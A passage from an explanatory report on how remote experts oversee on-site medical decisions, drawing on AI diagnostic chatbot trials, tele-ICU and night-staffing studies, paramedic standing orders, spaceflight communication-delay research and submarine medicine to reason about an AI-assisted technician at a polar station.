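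Some services limit the delay. At Alan Health, a telehealth company, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. The service excludes high-risk conversations. Vedadi and colleagues point out that its capacity depends on the number of clinicians on duty, which is the constraint their own system was meant to remove.

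### Real patients in Boston

AMIE's first test with real patients had much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. This version ran on newer Gemini 2.5 models and was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as matters to discuss with their doctor.

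A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the AI caused serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop. Right after the chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician then saw the patient at the appointment and could read the transcript and a summary beforehand.

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors added something three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct the date of an operation. The Lancet published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*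 (2026), an account of the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

The AI achieved this safety record with a strong immediate overseer, the opposite of the technician's situation. A layperson watching the same chats might not have noticed that a symptom needed checking. Live supervision also took up a physician's time for the whole conversation, so it could not produce the saving Google hoped to get from delayed review.

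AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. The 56% is well below the 81.7% in the simulated trial, even though the model was newer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the final diagnosis in Boston came from medical records eight weeks later, and no test had confirmed it in about half of the cases.

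Raters who did not know the source judged the diagnoses of AMIE and the clinicians to be of similar quality, but preferred the clinicians' plans on practicality and cost. The comparison was neither fair nor independent, because the clinicians had met the patients and many had read AMIE's list of diagnoses first. Some supervisors worried that such a list could *anchor* doctors, making them stick too closely to the first diagnosis they saw.

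The same difficulty affects much larger datasets. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, we can't tell from this figure how often the AI was right and how often they deferred to it.

Delayed review also failed when clinicians had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment, which they reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed in Boston. Staff had to store each transcript securely and e-mail it, and some clinicians disliked preparing for the same patient twice. In the other 44 surveys, clinicians had read the material, and in 33 of those they found it helpful. Two of the 100 patients never reached their scheduled appointment, one because the symptoms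 had gone and the other because she was outside Massachusetts. Neither came to harm, but a system that relies on later review needs a way to detect when the review does not take place.

The Boston study had no comparison group. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, that would compare the AI with standard practice in virtual care across the United States. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that the study was under way by August. Included Health (2026) has separately piloted an assistant for routine health questions, with clinicians in the loop and set procedures for passing difficult cases to them. A comparison with standard practice can show how well an AI and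 its supervisors do together. To find out whether the supervisors improve the AI's decisions, researchers would also have to rate its output before and after review, as Vedadi and colleagues did with actors.

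## Remote experts and bedside staff in hospitals and ambulances

Hospitals have long divided authority between staff who are with the patient and experts who are elsewhere. In intensive care at night, a junior doctor may treat a patient while the specialist is at home. An emergency doctor may act on a scan that a radiologist will not read until morning. A paramedic may have to call a physician before giving a drug.

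These arrangements involve real patients and real emergencies, but no AI. The person at the bedside is a trained doctor, nurse or paramedic, who usually works out what to do as well as doing it. The gap in expertise between that person and the remote expert is therefore much narrower than the gap between the technician at the polar station and the doctors overseas. The delays also differ.

| Setting | Who acts at once | When the expert answers |
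|---|---|---|
| Intensive care at night | Junior doctors and nurses | Usually within an hour, by telephone |
| Remote intensive care | Bedside doctors and nurses | At once by video, or at a daily round |
| Overnight scans | A trainee radiologist or an emergency doctor | Hours later |
| Ambulances | Paramedics | Within minutes, or in advance through standing orders |

Only the overnight scans involve a delay like the station's. The other three mainly test whether an expert has to be in the room and whether advice is enough.

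### A specialist in the unit or on the telephone

Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, compared two ways of covering the night at a 24-bed unit in Philadelphia, randomly assigning each week of a year to one of them. In some weeks, an *intensivist*, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, stayed in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the others, the daytime intensivists covered the night by telephone from home. Three residents (doctors in specialist training) worked in the unit every night. The unit expected them to discuss each new admission and critical event with an intensivist or a fellow (a more advanced trainee) within an hour.

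Among 1,598 patients, having the intensivist on site made no detectable difference to deaths in the unit or length of stay there. Of the patients whose first night fell in a week with an intensivist present, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others. The results were similar for patients who arrived at night, for the sickest patients, and in the months when the residents were least experienced. The uncertainty range for the risk of death runs from 10% lower to 28% higher with an intensivist present, so a modest benefit is still possible.

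Intensivists in the unit reported evaluating a median of four new patients and two others each night. Intensivists at home received a median of two calls, as did the fellows. The residents therefore probably handled some cases alone that an intensivist on site would have examined, with no measurable harm. Most residents who answered a survey thought the intensivist's presence improved care, but fewer than half of the residents responded.

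One explanation Kerlin and colleagues consider is that the daytime intensivists had already improved how the whole unit worked. An earlier study they cite, by Wallace and colleagues, fits this explanation. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower mortality in 22 American units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients by day, but not in 27 units where they did. If this explanation is right, the specialists had made much of their contribution before the night began, through treatment plans and established routines. The polar station is more like the first group of units, because no specialist has seen the cook before he falls ill.

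Some patients may also need an expert at the bedside. The review *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a study in which fewer premature babies died after a hospital introduced an on-site neonatologist or neonatology fellow. *Off hour admission to an intensivist-led ICU* found no higher mortality among patients admitted at night or on weekend evenings to three Dutch units where intensivists were not routinely present at those times. But the intensivist on call still saw every unstable patient and supervised critical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube, in person, which the polar station's doctors cannot do.

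Mortality may also miss some effects of waiting. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* examined 3,553 patients who died in hospitals whose intensive care units had strong daytime cover. Where an intensivist was also present at night, patients died an average of 2.5 days sooner after admission and were less likely to die at night. Both differences are possible signs of better end-of-life care, according to the study. Perhaps in hospitals without an intensivist at night, decisions to stop futile treatment had to wait for a specialist, which would have prolonged treatment without changing who survived.

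### Specialists who watch from elsewhere

In remote intensive care, specialists in a control centre follow patients in distant hospitals through cameras, monitors and electronic records. *The effect of telemedicine in critically ill patients* (Wilcox and Adhikari, 2012) pooled 11 early studies and found that the risk of dying in intensive care was 21% lower with such a service. All 11 compared patients before and after the service began, and none was randomised, so other improvements over the same period could have contributed to the result.

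Later studies of this kind are also mostly favourable. In *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU*, Watanabe, Ohsugi and colleagues (2023) reported that mortality in four Japanese units fell from 8.5% to 3.8%. But the two periods compared were three years apart, and the share of patients recovering from planned surgery had risen from 41% to 53%. Mortality also fell among patients at medium and high risk, so the change in patients probably doesn't explain the whole fall. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* (2026), which covered 26,684 Japanese patients, also found lower mortality after accounting for existing trends and patients' characteristics.

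The benefit is not universal. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* (2026) describes a study of more than 500 American hospitals in which only a minority of those that adopted remote intensive care had a statistically significant reduction. A national analysis of 66,522 patients on ventilators found no significant association.

### How much authority the bedside doctors gave away

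Some American hospitals let the bedside doctor decide how much the remote team may do for each patient. Essay and colleagues (2023), in *Managed Critical Care*, describe three levels:

1. The remote team may act without asking only in an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest.
2. It may also apply agreed best practices.
3. It may treat the patient as it sees fit.

The second level is a form of standing order, but it authorises the distant expert instead of the person on site. Hospitals differ widely in which level they choose. Wilcox and Adhikari report that in a study by Thomas and colleagues, local physicians gave the remote team full authority over 31% of patients and limited its authority to life-threatening events for 66%. In a study by Willmitch and colleagues, 97% of physicians chose the second level and 2% the third.

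If authority were the decisive ingredient, the studies that delegated more of it should show larger benefits. The table shows no such pattern.

| Study | What the remote doctors could do | Mortality after the service began |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Full treatment for 31% of patients, emergencies only for 66% | No clear change |
| Willmitch and colleagues | Full treatment for the patients of 2% of physicians, best practices for those of 97% | Risk of death in hospital 23% lower |
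| Sadaka and colleagues | Full treatment for 47% of patients, emergencies and approved protocols for the rest | Deaths in intensive care fell from 7.9% to 3.8% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Advice on treatment, without writing orders | Deaths in intensive care fell from 8.5% to 3.8% |

The third study is the most informative because both levels of authority operated in the same unit. Sadaka, Palagiri and colleagues (2013), in *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*, report similar results at the two levels but do not give the figures. The bedside doctors chose the level, so the two groups of patients may have differed. Even the lower level let the remote doctors treat emergencies and follow protocols, which may have been enough to produce similar results.

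*Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies with 477,637 patients. The risk of dying in intensive care was 18% lower than with standard care when remote teams had the authority to make decisions. When they only gave advice, there was no advantage, and patients stayed about a third of a day longer.

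That title overstates what the comparison shows. Hospitals that grant authority usually differ in other ways too. In the studies where Wilcox and Adhikari recorded how much authority physicians delegated, the remote team also monitored patients' data continuously. A team that monitors continuously may notice a problem hours before one that waits for a call, regardless of who orders the treatment.

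Data on individual patients can mislead in the opposite direction. Essay and colleagues analysed records from American hospitals and found, after adjusting for age and severity, that the odds of death were 25% higher when the remote team had more than emergency authority. They suspect that bedside doctors handed over more control when patients were getting worse. However, severity scores on admission were similar at all three levels of remote authority, so this explanation requires that patients got worse later in the stay, which the scores do not capture. Consulting physicians also granted wider authority more often than the physicians managing the patient's care did, perhaps because they felt less responsible for the patient.

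Remote doctors used their authority more where the local staff had less expertise. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, they gave about 5 orders a day in two units run by intensivists and about 18 a day in two that were not. Major interventions, such as managing a ventilator, made up 7% of the orders in the intensivist-run units and 26% in the others.

### Advice on trial in Brazil

*Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies covering about 2.2 million patients. All of them compared remote intensive care with ordinary care, not with another form of remote care, so none directly compared remote experts who had authority over treatment with those who could only advise. Only three of the studies were randomised, and none of those found lower mortality with remote care.

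The largest trial, TELESCOPE, took place in 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals. Its results appeared in 2024 and are summarized in Critical Care Reviews. Half of the units received a remote round every weekday, in which an intensivist, a nurse and a respiratory therapist reviewed the patients with the local team and recommended treatment. These units also received 19 treatment protocols and monthly performance meetings. The other half continued their usual care.

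Among 15,230 patients, the average stay was 8.1 days in the units with remote rounds and 7.1 days in the others. After adjustment, the difference could have been due to chance. The share of patients who died in hospital also did not clearly differ, at 41.6% in the units with remote rounds and 40.2% in the others.

The remote team's lack of authority does not look like the main reason for the result. The local staff accepted 74% of its 151,723 recommendations, so the power to give orders could have directly changed the response to at most the other 26%. Authority might still have mattered if the rejected recommendations were the most important ones, or if staff accepted recommendations but carried them out late.

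Lack of contact with the remote specialist is at least as plausible an explanation. The remote rounds reached patients on 68% of eligible weekdays. There were no rounds on weekends or holidays, so they covered roughly half of all patient-days. A patient who deteriorated in the evening might wait until the next morning, or until Monday, for the remote specialist's view. In addition, almost three quarters of the patients were admitted after the COVID-19 pandemic began, when bed shortages may have affected outcomes more than advice did.

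TELESCOPE also conflicts with the pattern from Wallace's study. The Brazilian units were chosen because they had no structured daily rounds led by an intensivist, so they should have had the most to gain. Perhaps the American units lacked specialists but had the staff and equipment to carry out a specialist's plan, while some of the Brazilian units did not have that staff and equipment.

Two German trials add little evidence that remote care affects survival. In Berlin, the remote programme ERIC led hospitals to follow standards of care more closely but did not improve clinical outcomes, according to dos Santos, Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial*. In the other trial, mortality was much higher in the group with remote care, but Pscheidl and colleagues attribute this largely to the selection of sicker patients.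 After adjustment for severity, there was no clear difference in mortality.

By contrast, *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes*, an observational study from Brazil, found that COVID-19 patients whose cases were discussed in remote rounds on a larger share of their days were less likely to die. But units that hold their rounds regularly may be better organised in general, and randomisation would remove that kind of difference.

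Advice from remote experts can change what bedside staff do, but the randomised evidence does not show that it saves lives, or that giving the experts authority would.

A second Brazilian trial, TELESCOPE 2, offers more help without changing who decides. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices* (Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 units that began with ordinary care and switched to the remote service in five groups, at staggered times and in random order. This lets researchers compare each unit with itself before the switch and with units that had not yet switched. The service adds pharmacists, physiotherapists, daily meetings about the patients most likely to deteriorate, and a channel for urgent questions that also works at weekends.

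The trial ran from January 2024 to January 2026. The researchers planned for 18,750 to 25,000 patients, enough to detect a reduction of about 1.1 days in an eight-day stay. They completed their analysis plan before closing the database and published the plan in October 2026. A good result would show that a fuller service helps, but not whether giving remote staff more authority would help, because they still only make recommendations.

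### Reading scans overnight

A patient with a head injury can't wait until morning for a radiologist, so in many hospitals a trainee radiologist or the emergency doctor reads the scan at night, treatment starts, and a specialist rereads the scan some hours later. The first reader's judgement takes effect at once, whereas in the AMIE trial nothing reached the patient before a physician approved it. This arrangement is closer to division (d) at the polar station, with a doctor in the AI's place.

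The usual measure of such a system is the rate of *major discrepancies*, the share of scans on which the specialist disagrees in a way that could affect treatment. This rate can be much higher than the rate at which delay harms patients. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital reads 10,000 scans overnight and the specialists find major discrepancies in 200. Doctors change the treatment in 100 of these cases, and in 10 the patient is worse off because the change came late. The major discrepancy rate is 2%, but delay caused harm in only 0.1% of the scans.

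In this example, a specialist working through the night would spare those 10 patients, while dropping the morning review would leave all 100 on the wrong treatment. A hospital therefore has to judge the value of the review separately from the harm caused by its delay. The same applies when experts check an AI's work the next day.

Scans suit delayed review unusually well. The specialist sees the same image as the first reader, whereas the doctors overseas depend on what the technician noticed and wrote down. The specialist also rereads every scan, including those the first reader felt sure about. A system that forwards only doubtful cases, as ASHABot did, misses mistakes made with confidence.

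A specialist who sees the first reader's report may be drawn towards its conclusion, just as people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues were drawn towards the AI answer they had researched. A correction also helps only if somebody can still act on it. A patient sent home at midnight has to be found and called back, and an unnecessary operation cannot be undone.

### Permission by radio, or permission in advance

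Standing orders let paramedics give some treatments without calling a physician. For others, they must first call a physician, who hears their description and may also see a heart tracing or live video. They can give the treatment only if the physician approves it, which delays it by minutes.

The earlier calculation applies here on a shorter timescale. Suppose paramedics choose the wrong treatment 3% of the time under a standing order and 2% of the time after a call, and an error causes a loss of 100 units. The call then prevents a loss of 1 unit on average. A five-minute call is worthwhile only if each minute of delay causes a loss of less than 0.2 units. That could be true for strong pain relief, but hardly for a patient whose heart has stopped.

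A comparison of standing orders with remote emergency physicians has to measure both errors and time to treatment. Standing orders are expected to save time, so a study that reports only that saving adds little. If a trial of remote physicians finds fewer errors, it also needs to show whether patients waited longer for treatment, or whether paramedics could start something useful during the call.

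The physician also relies on the paramedic's description of the patient, which may be incomplete. If the paramedic has overlooked weakness in one leg, a physician who hears only about chest pain may approve the same wrong drug that a standing order would have allowed. A good standing order can be safer in this respect because it can require the paramedic to check for specific signs before giving the drug. In a rushed conversation, the paramedic and physician may skip those checks.

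Standing orders are easiest to defend when the treatment is urgent and staff can see that the order's conditions are met, as when a monitor shows a heart rhythm that needs a shock. A standing order for the clot drug at the polar station is harder to defend, because nobody there can see whether the patient's aorta is intact.

### Who decides when to call

In all four settings, staff on site may begin treatment without waiting for the best-qualified person. The settings differ in how a case reaches the expert. The radiologist rereads everything. A remote intensive care team may watch patients continuously or see them once a day. The paramedic calls when a rule requires it. The residents in Philadelphia had to report every admission and critical event, but they had to recognise for themselves which events were critical.

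Training matters most at that point. A resident who cannot manage a failing lung can usually recognize the problem, can describe it in terms the intensivist understands, and can keep the patient alive during the call. Kerlin and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for units with fewer or less well-trained residents. The technician's training falls well outside the range they studied, so the trial gives no reason to think that a distant doctor can replace one working beside her.

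Bedside staff can also have good reasons to refuse advice. The Brazilian teams turned down a quarter of the recommendations, and some of the teams probably knew that a drug was out of stock or that the patient's condition had changed since the round. The technician could report such facts too, but she could not tell which of them made the AI's plan unsafe.

The rule requiring a call for every new admission may carry over better than the telephone itself, because it does not depend on how confident the residents feel. The doctors could likewise require the polar station's assistant to message them whenever it proposes a drug from a fixed list, a vital sign crosses a set limit, or the technician asks it to. The assistant would then have to report these cases even if it was wrongly certain of its diagnosis.

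## Experiments with communication delay in spaceflight

The hospital studies compared different kinds of expert cover, but none set how long the expert took to answer. Space agencies deliberately delay communication between a crew and its ground controllers and observe how the work changes, because missions to the Moon and Mars will face such delays.

Crews on the International Space Station depend on immediate help from the ground. At any given moment, more than 80 specialists watch the station's data, plan repairs and oversee the crew's procedures, according to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives an expected round-trip delay of 5 to 14 seconds for messages to the Moon, mostly because of the relay network. For Mars, the delay is roughly 3 to 23 minutes each way, according to the guideline *Cardiopulmonary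 resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight* (Hinkelbein, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2020).

Parisi and colleagues examined failures on Apollo and the space station, and estimated which tasks the crew would have to take over as the communication delay grew.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew has to take over |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Very little, since the ground can command the vehicle and intervene at once |
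| About 3 seconds | Piloting and other direct manual control |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Catching some mistakes as they happen |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes | All immediate responses to unexpected failures |

The rows above 3 seconds are informed guesses, because no crew has flown with such a delay. They are based partly on the case of a cooling pump that shut down on the space station in 2013. Controllers restarted it from the ground while colleagues worked out which systems to switch off, and the full repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work. On the way to Mars, four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms and restart the pump themselves. Controllers would still help with planning and analysis, but they would not risk sending commands without knowing the vehicle's current state. If the polar station's doctors could control the infusion pump from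 overseas, they might also be right not to do so, because their information about the patient would be hours old.

### Findings from simulated missions

NASA researchers Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 20 years of work on communication delay in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions*. Of the 52 studies they coded, only 15 were both relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. Two of those 15 used lunar delays, which the researchers put at 4 to 12 seconds each way. They excluded telemedicine, so the review probably understates how much medical research exists.

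Communication delay mostly hurt team performance. In a laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when messages were delayed, mainly if they spoke instead of typing. There were also signs that teams without a delay made more incorrect repairs. If that is right, a forced pause may make people think before they act, but the evidence is too thin to justify adding a delay deliberately.

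Longer delays did not always make the work harder. In a field simulation of Mars exploration, scientists on the ground advised a crew collecting samples. With a five-minute delay each way, the scientists made more "frantic" decisions because they still hoped to influence what the crew was doing. With a longer delay, they knew they could not, and took a more measured approach. A remote reviewer whose advice arrives almost in time may therefore be tempted to direct details that the people on site should handle. However, another study in the same programme found little difference between delays of five and ten minutes.

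Crews in HERA, NASA's simulated spacecraft, ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to their current task. In one HERA experiment, four of five messages reached their destination without a delay, but only one of five did with a delay of 180 seconds. At the polar station, a locked drug cabinet would enforce the doctors' refusal even if the technician never read their message, but nothing would enforce their advice about monitoring the cook.

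Some crews liked the delay. Interviewees told Karasinski and colleagues about fewer distractions and less micromanagement, although some also described severe loneliness. In a 105-day simulated Mars mission, crew members welcomed greater freedom to plan their own work, but the researchers introduced the freedom and the delay together, so they could not separate their effects. Better tools may help crews more than flight controllers. In a simulation with tools designed for delay, the crew's workload fell as the delay increased, while the flight controllers' workload rose.

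Lunar delays remain the largest gap in the research. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned laboratory study in which pairs of participants, one acting as astronaut and one as flight controller, would work with delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds. Comparing several delays on the same task could show the delay at which performance starts to fall, which most earlier studies could not show.

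### Astronauts and mission controllers

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes ten tasks that three astronauts on the station carried out with 18 people on the ground. Six tasks had no added delay, and four had a delay of 50 seconds each way, which NASA's operations staff considered long enough for the study and short enough to be safe. According to a summary by Karasinski and colleagues, the astronauts reported lower well-being and worse communication during the delayed tasks, and the delay was associated with stress and frustration.

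The study used trained astronauts in a real spacecraft, but it was small and its tasks were mild. The delayed tasks included weekly cleaning, spacesuit maintenance and loading rubbish into a cargo ship. Operations staff had been wary of including dangerous tasks, and the astronauts said that some tasks needed too little conversation to test the delay. The researchers delayed voice, text and video but not the station's technical data, so ground staff could still see the state of the equipment immediately, which they could not do for a crew near Mars.

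Communication delays can also hurt the performance of people on the ground. In *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, Diamond, Leon and de León (2025) studied mission controllers during a 21-day simulated mission that included a period with a 20-minute delay each way. The controllers completed every task in real time but left 16.7% of the delayed tasks incomplete (12.5% of the routine ones and 33.3% of those involving something abnormal). Six of their record forms contained errors during the delay, compared with one in real time.

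Abnormal events raised the controllers' average workload rating by about 19 points when communication was in real time, while adding the delay raised it by only 5 or 6 points. But the delay also coincided with more unfinished work, so a reviewer who does not feel overloaded may still be falling behind. This was an exploratory study of one mission, and the percentages could be quite different in another.

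### Training and message protocols

Conversations with a communication delay easily become confused because two people send messages at the same time, or an answer arrives after the other person has asked something else. Mosier and Fischer developed communication protocols to help people keep track of each topic and the order in which messages were sent, and tested the protocols in HERA and in an underwater habitat.

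Karasinski and colleagues report that crew members trained in these protocols rated their communication with mission control about as effective on days with a delay as on days without one. Untrained crew members gave much lower ratings on days with a delay. Mission controllers complained that untrained crews followed procedures poorly and needed time-consuming extra help.

The main result concerns how effective the crews felt their communication was, not whether they did the work correctly. But the protocols address a real danger for the polar station. Suppose the technician asks at 2 a.m. whether to continue the aspirin, and reports at 4 a.m. that the cook's left leg has become weak. At 8 a.m. the doctors reply, "Yes, continue." She cannot tell whether they had read about the weakness, which could be a sign of a torn aorta. If every reply included the question it answered and the time of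 the latest observation the doctors had seen, she could tell whether this one was out of date.

### Guiding untrained hands

Some medical tasks need constant feedback, and even a short delay slows them down. The suturing trial by Yeam and colleagues, which used a four-second delay, had only four students in each group. The delayed group took an average of 1,471 seconds to complete five stitches, compared with 791 seconds for the other group. The gap narrowed as the students learned. If waiting accounts for all the extra time, that time equals 170 four-second pauses. At 20 minutes each, 170 pauses would take about 57 hours.

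The instructor's average workload rating was 65 out of 100 with the delay and 47 without it, and the frustration rating almost doubled, from 44 to 85. But a single surgeon gave all these ratings and almost certainly noticed which students had the delay.

Two assessors who did not know which students had the delay gave the delayed group an average of 4.6 points out of 8 for quality and the other group 6.0. This difference was not statistically significant, but eight people are far too few to show that quality was unaffected. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the effect of the delay on quality could have been anywhere from a loss of about three points to a gain of half a point. Even the extra time is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 3 to 19 minutes. Yeam and colleagues suggest that guiding crew members through small procedures with such a delay "may be relatively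 safe", but this result is too uncertain to support that.

Komorowski and Fleming tested a medical procedure without a remote expert in *Intubation after rapid sequence induction performed by non-medical personnel during space exploration* (2015). At a simulated Mars base in the Utah desert, five crew members with no medical training beyond first aid anaesthetised a mannequin and put a breathing tube into its windpipe. Each had practised for 20 to 30 minutes a few days earlier, and they had only a slide presentation with embedded videos to guide them. All five succeeded, three at the first attempt, and the simulated patient had no severe complications.

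The researchers made the task much easier than it would be in a real emergency. The drugs were already in labelled syringes, a drip was in place, and the simulated patient's oxygen level fell unusually slowly. The crew members did not have to decide whether the patient needed an operation. They scored a median of 16 out of 20 for technical skills but only 10 out of 20 for skills such as anticipating problems, weighing risks and reassessing decisions. Similarly, the polar station's technician might inject a drug correctly by following instructions without being qualified to decide whether the cook should have it.

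### When an answer comes too late

The limit of remote help is clearest in cardiac arrest. On a Mars mission, a reply would take between 6 and 46 minutes, whereas successful resuscitation often takes less than 15. Hinkelbein and colleagues therefore advise the crew to contact Earth during resuscitation only if someone who isn't treating the patient is free to do it. Even when Mars is close enough for a reply within 15 minutes, the first minutes require everyone's attention. The break-even wait calculated earlier depended on how much better the expert's judgement was, but in cardiac arrest even a perfect answer would usually arrive too late to help restart the heart.

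The guideline also covers who may end a resuscitation attempt. The crew member with the highest medical qualification decides, after consulting Earth if possible, or alone if the delay is too long. Stopping is irreversible, while continuing is a holding action that exhausts the crew and uses up drugs they may need later. Hinkelbein and colleagues give the decision to someone on board, even if that person is not a doctor, because nobody else can make it in time. They had to rely on expert opinion, since no astronaut has had a cardiac arrest in space apart from those who died when their spacecraft was lost.

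NASA calls the wider transfer of responsibility *Earth-independent medical operations*. *Enabling Human Space Exploration Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)* (Levin, Steller and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a gradual shift of the leading medical role from Earth to the spacecraft. Evacuation takes less than a day from the space station, but it could take two weeks from the Moon and as long as the mission itself from Mars. Teams on Earth would remain responsible for screening, planning and prevention, and specialists there would still give advice. The crew would have to keep a patient stable until that advice arrived and anticipate the specialists' questions to avoid repeated exchanges.

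### An AI assistant for the crew medical officer

*The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system* (Russell, Burian and colleagues, 2023) proposes using software to supplement the 40 hours of training given to a medical officer who is not a doctor. In the paper's preliminary simulations of a 26-month mission, raising the crew's medical skills from those of a basic emergency technician to those of an experienced physician reduced deaths by at least 34%. Better diagnosis and decision-making helped more than better manual skills. However, the simulations assume the improvement in skill and do not test whether software can provide it. This assumption may be optimistic, because members of the public using a chatbot in the experiment by Bean and colleagues did much worse than the chatbot alone.

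Russell and colleagues also imagine an astronaut who is struck on the chest. The software first identifies a bruise as the likely injury, but it keeps checking and later detects signs of a collapsed lung. It recommends oxygen, tells the medical officer to wait for advice from Earth, and meanwhile teaches the officer how to release trapped air with a needle. This resembles division (e) at the polar station, because temporary measures are taken on site and the invasive step waits until the experts reply. In their version without the software, a reply takes 45 minutes to several hours. The officer must then choose between the advice from Earth, a written protocol and a mixture of the two, while the patient struggles to breathe.

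NASA and Google's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, the proof of concept that Kelly described, is software of this kind. It takes a patient's history, guides an examination, lists possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. In *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025), three physicians, one of them also an astronaut, graded it on three cases. It scored 74% for flank pain, 80% for ear pain and 88% for an ankle injury.

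These are marks in a clinical examination, so a score of 80% does not mean that the assistant diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. Three cases are also too few to show how often it makes a dangerous mistake, and none of them resembled the cook's chest pain. The test used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which newer models have long since surpassed. More importantly for oversight, it did not measure whether a medical officer would notice when the assistant was wrong.

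Later work has focused on making the assistant usable in space. The first prototype ran on remote computers, so it would have failed whenever the crew lost contact with Earth. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by June 2026 NASA was testing a version that runs entirely on local hardware, though only on the ground. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology* (Le, 2026) describes a simulated mission in which the assistant worked with a portable ultrasound scanner and reduced the need for help from Earth. This shows that the parts work together, which is much easier than showing that the diagnoses are right.

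The medical officer formally has the final decision. Kelly describes the assistant as support for the officer's decisions. *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a newer voice-guided robot, which has an 85% success rate, will perform tasks "without ever replacing human decision-making". This is division (a), but an officer with 40 hours of training may be unable to judge the diagnoses behind the treatments they would approve.

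## Medical records from submarines, polar stations and ships

Researchers who simulate a space mission can set the exact length of a delay, but nobody in the simulation becomes dangerously ill. Crews on submarines, at polar stations and on ships have for decades treated real emergencies far from any hospital. Their records show how standing orders and holding actions have worked over hundreds of patrols and voyages.

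### A corpsman at sea and a doctor ashore

A US Navy submarine has a crew of 120 or more and usually carries no doctor. An *independent duty corpsman*, an enlisted sailor with medical training, provides all the medical care aboard. *An Overview of the Unique Field of Submarine Medicine* (Beardslee, Lawson and Regis, 2019) describes a 16-month course that covers diseases of each organ system, radiation health and life on submarines. *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* (Prucka, Shelhamer and Cordero, 2026) puts the medical training at one year. Corpsmen serve elsewhere before they take the course, for example in a hospital or with the Marines. Beardslee and colleagues compare their level of practice to that of a physician assistant or nurse practitioner.

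The corpsman prescribes drugs under standing medical orders. The Navy provides written protocols for kidney stones, suicidal thoughts, acute abdominal pain and soft tissue infections, because these conditions may not call for immediate evacuation and the corpsman may have to manage them for a long time. For soft tissue infections, the submarine corpsman has more authority than corpsmen on surface ships, who can usually stay in contact with the shore and have no protocol that lets them treat these infections without a physician's direct supervision.

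The corpsman messages a doctor ashore for advice on a difficult case and may wait up to 24 hours for the answer. The doctor usually replies within a few hours, but the submarine may not be able to receive the reply immediately. Until it arrives, the corpsman treats the patient alone, using reference books and a few laboratory tests, without internet access. Beardslee and colleagues say that corpsmen must be able to care for a patient for three days or more with what they have on board.

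The doctor ashore recommends treatment and advises the submarine's commanding officer and a senior submarine officer ashore about evacuation, but does not order it. Evacuation can reveal the submarine's position and end its mission. It also endangers the patient, who may fall overboard or be crushed while moving from the deck to the rescue vehicle.

The latency is close to that at the fictional polar station, and the authority is closest to division (c), action within standing orders. However, a corpsman can examine a painful abdomen and judge whether the written conditions apply. The technician would have to rely on the AI for much of that judgement, so the Navy's experience is better evidence of how standing orders work for trained corpsmen than of how they would work for her.

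### Appendicitis without a surgeon

Appendicitis best illustrates how this system works. It is common in young adults and can be fatal, and the standard treatment is an operation that corpsmen are not trained to perform.

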